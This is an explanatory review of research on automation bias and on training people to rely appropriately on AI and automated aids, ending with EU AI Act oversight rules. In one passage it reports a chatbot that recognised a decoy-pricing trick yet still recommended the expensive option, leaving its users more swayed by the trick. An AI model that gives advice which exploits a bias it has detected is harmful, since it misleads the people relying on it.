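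Of the 108 students who had not yet played, 72.2% chose to race, the wrong option, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The paper's abstract describes trained students as 29% less likely to make the wrong choice, but these figures give a reduction of 13 percentage points, or 19% in relative terms.

The students picked their own training dates, so better decision-makers might have signed up earlier. Trained students scored higher on a short reasoning test, but Sellier and colleagues still found an effect after adjusting for this. They also compared students who played in the three days before the case with those who played in the three days after it, since these groups should be more alike, and found a larger difference (48.0% compared with 72.7%). These checks make self-selection a less likely explanation, though random assignment would have been better.

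Whether the effect lasted is less certain. Of the 57 students who had played at least six weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race. Sellier and colleagues report that this was not significantly different from the 56.8% among students who had played more recently. But the group was small, and its result is not clearly different from the 72.2% among untrained students either. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* also points out that the finding comes from a single field experiment.

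### Training people who forecast world events

The Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments for a US intelligence agency from 2011 to 2015, tested training on people who made forecasts for months at a time. Each year, volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Russia testing an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a course, less than an hour long, that taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, change a forecast in proportion to the strength of new evidence, and average independent estimates.

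Mellers and her colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which averages the squared distance between forecasts and outcomes. Trained forecasters had better scores in all four years, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%, and they kept their lead until the end of each tournament, roughly nine months after it began. Because the score squares the distances, these percentages overstate how much closer the forecasts came to the outcomes. A forecaster who was always 30 points away from the outcome would improve her score by 10% if she reduced that distance to 28.5 points. The researchers found that training improved calibration and also helped forecasters separate events that happened from events that didn't.

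It is hard to tell which part of the course helped. In the first year, another group learned to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, and its scores improved by 11%, as much as the probability group's. In the fourth year, forecasts were more accurate when people said they had based them on similar past events. But people chose which principles to cite, so careful forecasters may have cited this one more often. Forecasts were less accurate when people cited a post-mortem, probably because people conduct post-mortems after a forecast has gone wrong.

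Practice is also hard to separate from effort. People who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, which the researchers attributed to focused practice. But someone who returns to a question often can also use the latest news, which improves her score even if she has learned nothing about forecasting. Having taken part in an earlier tournament made no significant difference. All the forecasters could see their own scores, so the experiment can't show what feedback added.

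### A chatbot that asks questions instead of answering them

People might also learn to reason better from an AI that prompts them to think. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organization that applies psychology to public policy, tested this in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a study of 3,793 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States. Some participants worked alone, and others could choose to use a chatbot. A third group had to consult a chatbot that could give them answers, and a fourth had to consult one that asked them questions and had instructions not to give answers.

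In the anchoring problem, participants saw a number they knew was random, either 100 or 50,000. They said whether the number of babies born each day in the United States was above or below it, and then estimated the number of births. Another problem tested *outcome bias*, or judging a decision by its result. Participants imagined being taxi drivers who had taken the route with the lower risk of delay (11%, compared with 15%), and half of them learned that their passenger had missed a flight. A third problem tested the *sunk cost* effect by asking whether people would keep a worse meeting room because they had already paid for it.

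| Effect of the bias | No chatbot | Chatbot that answers | Chatbot that asks questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: rise in the median estimate with the higher anchor | 24,000 | 2,000 | About 20,000 |
| Outcome bias: increase in people choosing the worse route | 32 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Sunk cost: increase in people keeping the worse room | 29 points | 16 points | 24 points |

The chatbot that gave answers reduced all three biases. The differences between the questioning chatbot and no chatbot were not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that prompting people to reflect reduced these biases.

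Anchoring probably fell because many people copied the chatbot's answer, not because they reasoned better. The correct answer is about 9,900 births a day, which a chatbot can supply. With the lower anchor, the median estimate was about 600 among people who worked alone but close to 9,000 among those who had to use the answering chatbot, which is consistent with copying. Copying a correct answer is sensible, but it doesn't teach people to resist the next anchor.

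The chatbot could also make a bias worse. When BIT added a poor-value magazine subscription to make an expensive one look attractive, the answering chatbot identified the trick but still recommended the expensive subscription. People who used this chatbot were more influenced by the trick than people who worked alone.

At the end, BIT removed the chatbots and gave everyone new versions of the magazine and sunk cost problems. The groups did not differ significantly, so the answering chatbot's benefit for sunk costs did not carry over. BIT did not repeat the anchoring or outcome problems.

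People were more likely to drop out if they were given a chatbot. Of those who started, 94% finished in the group without a chatbot, compared with 70% in the group with the answering chatbot and 65% in the group with the questioning one. BIT acknowledges that many of these results could shrink or even reverse if the people who dropped out would have answered very differently.

### From textbook problems to real models

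Some of the problems in Steib's trial concerned software. In one, 0.5% of people are banned football fans, and a facial-recognition system flags 80% of banned fans and 1% of everyone else, so a flagged person has a 29% chance of being banned. Others involved a plagiarism checker and COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending. The scores in the table combine these problems with others, such as medical tests, but the arithmetic is the same, so students who can do it for a blood test should be able to do it for a software flag.

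That makes the training most promising for people who receive a flag along with accurate figures for sensitivity, specificity and the base rate. The radiologists tested by Branch and colleagues had all of these but still overestimated the chance of cancer by 30 percentage points. Counts could also help people who give a model too little weight. The Danish physicians responded equally to positive and negative results from an AI with 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity, although a negative result was stronger evidence. If half of 1,000 patients were infected, 600 would test positive, 400 of them infected, and 400 would test negative, 100 of them infected. A positive result therefore raises the risk from 50% to 67%, while a negative one lowers it to 25%, which is easier to see from the counts than from the sensitivity and specificity.

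Every problem in Steib's trial required students to combine a base rate with a test result. A physician who has practised only such problems may be more likely to count the base rate twice when a model gives her a calibrated probability. A course for users of machine-learning models should therefore include cases where the model's probability should be used unchanged, so that people learn to check whether a probability already includes the base rate before they adjust it.

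Textbook problems also leave out the user's own evidence. A radiologist who has already seen a shadow on an X-ray would need counts for patients with such a shadow, and a course in probability can't provide those counts.

Finally, a flag on a busy screen lacks the cue to calculate that a textbook problem provides. *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning as a Pathway Toward Active Thinking and Explainable AI* (2025) proposes teaching students to build Bayesian networks, diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another, partly to reduce automation bias. A written test could show whether students had learned the method. To find out whether they would still check a model's advice, researchers would have to watch them use a model weeks later, without a reminder, as Sellier and colleagues did with the racing case.

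## Training people to work with an automated aid

A physician who has learned from a probability course to combine a model's flag with a base rate still needs to know how often that model misses a tumor and which patients it tends to misjudge. Training about the aid itself aims to teach this, and ranges from a short warning to hours of practice with an aid that fails. Training that only makes people more suspicious will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. A fair test therefore has to count both errors, though many experiments count only over-reliance.

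### Warning people about automation bias

Skitka's second cockpit experiment compared three sets of instructions. The 144 students, working alone or in pairs, all heard that the aid was reliable but imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. The table shows the rest of each set of instructions and how many of the aid's six wrong directives the students followed.

| Instructions | What students heard | Wrong directives followed |
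|---|---|---|
| Normal | They could check directives against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| Order to verify | They must check every directive | 3.31 |
| Training on automation bias | They must check every directive, because people tend to rely too much on such aids and make omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Skitka reports that the students trained on automation bias made significantly fewer commission errors than either of the other groups. Their advantage over students with normal instructions is convincing, but it is less certain that they did better than students who were only told to verify, because each group had only about 32 individuals or pairs, and the number of errors varied so much within groups that chance could produce a difference of 0.72 errors. Even the trained students followed 43% of the wrong directives.

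Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, which made no difference. The word appeared whether the directive was right or wrong, so it didn't help students decide which ones to check.

None of the instructions reduced omission errors, and *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version of the study, reports the same result. A likely reason is that a trained student remembers to check the gauges when the aid gives a directive, but has no such cue when it is silent. To avoid omission errors, she would have to keep watching the gauges throughout the flight while also tracking a moving target.

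Skitka counted only the two kinds of error, so the experiment can't show whether trained students also ignored more of the correct directives. They probably had little reason to, because a student who checked a correct directive would see that it agreed with the gauge, which was always right. A radiologist given the same warning has no such gauge, so if she has misread an image, looking again may only make her more confident in rejecting a correct flag.

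Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is too pessimistic if it means training does nothing, since Skitka's training cut commission errors by a third. But it fits the results for omission errors, and no warning in these experiments came close to eliminating either kind of error.

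The content of a warning may matter. *Check the box!* describes an experiment in which people used an AI system to help with hiring. They checked the system's output more thoroughly after reading that it could make errors, but not after reading that they were responsible for the decision. Accountability also did not help the pilots Mosier studied.

Longer courses are now appearing in medicine. In a pilot, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do before working with a chatbot. It is hard to say how much such courses help. The physicians whom Qazi and colleagues misled with planted errors had all taken 20 hours of training, so the study had no untrained group to compare them with.

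### Practice with an aid that fails

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether seeing an aid fail affects people differently from reading that it can. They studied 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised the same simulated space capsule that Manzey used in later work. The aid was meant to raise an alarm when a fault occurred and to diagnose the fault.

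All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, each student met ten faults, and the aid missed two of them for half the students and caught all ten for the rest. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, missed another soon afterwards and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

| | Students who had seen misses | Students with only a warning |
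|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |

The warning alone did very little, since four-fifths of the students who had only heard it overlooked the first fault the aid missed. After that one failure on the job, they did about as well on the second as the students who had seen two failures in training. The benefit of the training was that students could learn the lesson without overlooking a real fault, which matters a great deal if one missed fault could kill the crew.

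Some of the difference was reasonable inference. A student who starts out considering every miss rate equally likely, and then sees the aid miss two faults out of ten, should put the probability that it misses the next one at 25%. If it catches all ten, she should put it at 8%. The students who had seen no misses therefore had less reason to keep watch. They were still obliged to follow an instruction to check, but the practice corrected students' beliefs about the aid as well as their habits.

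The training's effect was also narrow. Students who had seen missed alarms watched more carefully for them, but checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did. About 74% of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students met wrong diagnoses in practice. Those students checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch more closely when the aid was silent.

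Narrow learning is useful because a missed alarm is not strong evidence that an aid's diagnoses are wrong. Trainees who lost trust in everything the aid did would go from relying on it too much to relying on it too little. But narrow learning also means that training has to include a failure of every important function. That is feasible for an aid that gives an alarm and a diagnosis, but much harder for a chatbot that can misquote a guideline, overlook a drug interaction or invent a symptom.

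Seeing an aid fail early can make people less likely to accept its later errors, at least within one session. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 students work with a similar aid that gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one. For half the students, the aid had also given a wrong diagnosis at the start. Only two of those 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before. The number of correct diagnoses before the final error made no significant difference.

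With only 11 errors, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Five of the 11 students who made them had opened every reading that contradicted the diagnosis, so training people to look in more places would not have helped those five. Students who had seen the early failure opened slightly more of the necessary readings (97% compared with 92%) and did not take significantly longer. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after that failure, recovered slowly and never reached the other group's level. Someone who works with a very reliable aid may go months without seeing a failure, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show whether she would still check the readings after that long.

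### When lower trust has nothing to check against

Students in the capsule could always find out whether the aid was right by opening the readings, so when they trusted it less, they checked more and got the right answer. In many uses of machine learning, the user can't check whether the model is right, and lower trust may only make her follow it less.

In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), researchers asked participants to "debug" an AI system by examining its performance critically, hoping this would teach them when to rely on it. Instead, participants relied on it less after the exercise and were no better at telling good advice from bad. The researchers suspect that seeing the system's weaknesses early put people off.

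Practice with failures can teach people a false error rate. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, for both ill and healthy patients, but a training course plants errors in 40% of its cases. A physician who assumes those cases are representative will think the model is right 60% of the time. If she gives a patient a 30% chance of pneumonia and the model then flags the patient, she will raise her estimate to 39%, when it should be 89%. A course meant to prevent automation bias will have taught her to give the model too little weight, which is automation neglect. Trainers can avoid this by telling trainees the real error rate and explaining that the course includes extra errors on purpose.

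### Teaching people where a model errs

It is more useful to teach people that a model tends to be wrong on images taken at night than to teach them only that it can be wrong. Suppose half the images are taken by day and half at night. A model is right on 90% of the daytime images and 60% of the night-time ones, and a person is right on 75% of each. Both are right 75% of the time overall, so knowing the model's overall accuracy gives her no reason to prefer either. If she follows the model by day and her own judgment at night, she is right 82.5% of the time. She makes fewer errors of both over-reliance and under-reliance, which she could not achieve by changing her general level of trust in the model.

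In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues published a method for finding such rules automatically. It searches for groups of similar cases where people rely on a model too much or too little. A language model then describes each group. During an onboarding session, users practise on examples from each group, receive feedback and read the rule.

Onboarding made people about five percentage points more accurate at finding traffic lights in blurred images with the model's help. In a second task, answering questions with a chatbot's help, onboarding did not improve accuracy. The researchers suggested that the chatbot's explanations already contained clues about when to trust it. Showing people the recommendations about when to rely on the chatbot, without the practice, made them slower and less accurate.

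General instruction in machine learning has had weaker effects. Chiang and Yin (2022) gave lay people different tutorials, then tested them on cases similar to the model's training data and on cases unlike its training data, where the model was less accurate. A suitable tutorial reduced over-reliance on the model in the unfamiliar cases among participants who were good at the task themselves, but had little effect on those who were bad at it. This makes sense, because ignoring an unreliable model only helps people who have a reasonable answer of their own.

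Both approaches depend on someone knowing where the model fails. The developers can measure this if they have many past cases with known outcomes, but a rule learned in one hospital may be wrong in another with different scanners and patients, or after the developers update the model.

### Showing people how accurate they and the model are

Radiologists rarely learn how their accuracy compares with a model's. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, gave eight radiologists this information. In the first stage, each radiologist checked 75 patients' MRI scans for prostate cancer, giving a final answer for each patient after seeing the AI's prediction. At least 30 days later, the radiologists saw their own accuracy, the AI's, and their accuracy with its help. They had to answer a question about these figures before judging 100 patients, 50 of whom they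 had seen before. This time, the AI's prediction appeared from the start.

In the first stage, the AI was right on 69.3% of patients. The radiologists were right on 63.2% alone and 66.2% with its help. When its answer differed from their first one, they switched only 20% of the time. The answers they kept in these cases were right 44% of the time, so they would have done better by switching every time.

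Feedback did not solve this problem. For the 50 patients who appeared in both stages, accuracy with the AI was 65.7% before the feedback and 64.7% after, and none of the measures changed significantly. Radiologists agreed with the AI slightly more often in the second stage (78.4% of patients, up from 75.5%), but when they overruled it, they were right only 35% of the time.

Even the small rise in agreement may have nothing to do with feedback, because the researchers changed two things at once. The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's study, who received no feedback, also agreed with a model slightly more when they saw its output from the start. The stages also included some different patients.

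The feedback was weaker evidence for the AI than it looks. An average radiologist learned that she was right on 47 patients and the AI on 52. Of the roughly 23 patients they disagreed on, the AI was right on about 14 and she was right on nine. Chance could easily produce such a split between two equally good readers. She had some reason to lean toward the AI when she was unsure, but not to abandon a diagnosis she felt confident about. She also could not tell from the figures which of her disagreements with the AI were mistakes.

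More frequent feedback doesn't guarantee success either. People who identified distorted objects saw the correct answer after every image and used the AI very well, but the fact-checkers who worked with GPT-4o also learned every answer and still trusted their own evidence too much. Perhaps feedback on images is easier to learn from than feedback on statements about history, because pictures of the same kind of object look much alike.

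If people underuse a model because they are overconfident, correcting their self-confidence may help. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma and colleagues tried three ways to do this: asking people why they might be wrong, having them think of their confidence as a bet, and showing them how their confidence compared with their accuracy. This reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance. A warning about automation bias is meant to reduce over-reliance, so a trainer needs to know which error trainees make before choosing an approach.

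### Making people think before they see the answer

Some researchers build a prompt into the task instead of training people beforehand. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) called such prompts *cognitive forcing functions*. In their experiment, 199 people tried to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by choosing ingredients to replace. Some had to give an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked.

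These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, but people tended to dislike the designs that worked best. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, who may need the help least.

Like Fogliato's radiologists, the prostate radiologists seldom switched to the model's answer after committing to their own, although both models were more accurate than the people using them. Requiring a first answer therefore makes people less likely to follow good advice as well as bad. Answering first can also take longer. On the shared patients, the prostate radiologists spent a median of 145 seconds per patient when they answered first and 116 seconds when they saw the AI from the start.

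Changing how the advice looks has a similar limitation. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three changes to a language model's advice, including a disclaimer and highlights on uncertain passages. The 400 participants answered logic questions or estimated numbers from images. The changes reduced over-reliance but generally did not make reliance more appropriate overall, because participants also became less willing to accept good advice.

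### Accuracy figures and traffic lights

A prompt that depends on the case could avoid this trade-off by making people cautious only when the advice is likely to be wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial they posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians, all with training in AI, diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

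Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a rating and colored light for each recommendation. Both were based on the average of confidence scores from three language models made by different companies. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three scores were 100%, and orange in between.

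Physicians who saw the accuracy figure and the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that a prompt can help physicians use a chatbot that makes serious errors, though the true benefit could be very small.

The score combines all six patients, and the researchers' summary gives no separate result for the three with correct recommendations, so it is unclear whether physicians also became more suspicious of correct advice. If they handled correct advice just as well as before, the lights must have raised their scores on the flawed cases by about 15 points. If the lights instead lowered their scores by five points when the advice was correct, the gain on flawed cases would be about 20 points. In that case, the lights would reduce average scores whenever the chatbot was wrong on fewer than about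 20% of patients, whereas in the trial it was wrong on half.

The meaning of a red light also depends on how often the chatbot errs. Suppose a red light appears on 80% of wrong recommendations and 30% of right ones. In the trial, where half the recommendations were wrong, a recommendation with a red light would have a 27% chance of being right. In a clinic where the chatbot is right 90% of the time, it would have a 77% chance. A physician who had learned in the trial to reject red recommendations would be wrong to keep doing so in the clinic, because she would be neglecting the lower base rate of chatbot errors there.

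The trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the lights, because physicians saw either both or neither. The lights also gave physicians new evidence, the opinions of other models, and using good evidence would improve their scores even if they reasoned exactly as before. That improvement is a good reason to install the lights, but it doesn't show that physicians would be less prone to automation bias without them.

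### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose applicants or banks assess borrowers. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. The overseers must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and decide to override it. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

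These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendment postponed the high-risk obligations by 16 months, to December 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices.

A broader duty on AI literacy already applies, though it has been weakened. The original Article 4, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required providers and users of AI systems to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The amended version requires them to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. They don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026).

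The experiments give little support for relying on awareness alone. Four-fifths of Bahner's students who had only been told that the aid could fail overlooked the first fault it missed. Skitka's students who were trained on automation bias knew about omission errors by name but made no fewer of them than the other groups. Awareness training did reduce commission errors, but in a cockpit where a glance at a gauge was enough to expose them. Errors in a credit score or a mammogram reading are seldom so easy to check.

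Article 14's other requirements have somewhat better support. Mozannar and colleagues taught people something close to understanding a system's limitations, and it helped in one of their two tasks. But an employer could try to satisfy the literacy duty with a slide presentation, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a presentation would change how people respond to a wrong flag six months later.

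Article 14 also names only the error of relying on an AI too much, not that of relying on it too little. A hospital that judged its physicians only by how rarely they followed an AI's mistakes would give its highest scores to the third of Danish physicians who ignored the tool completely.
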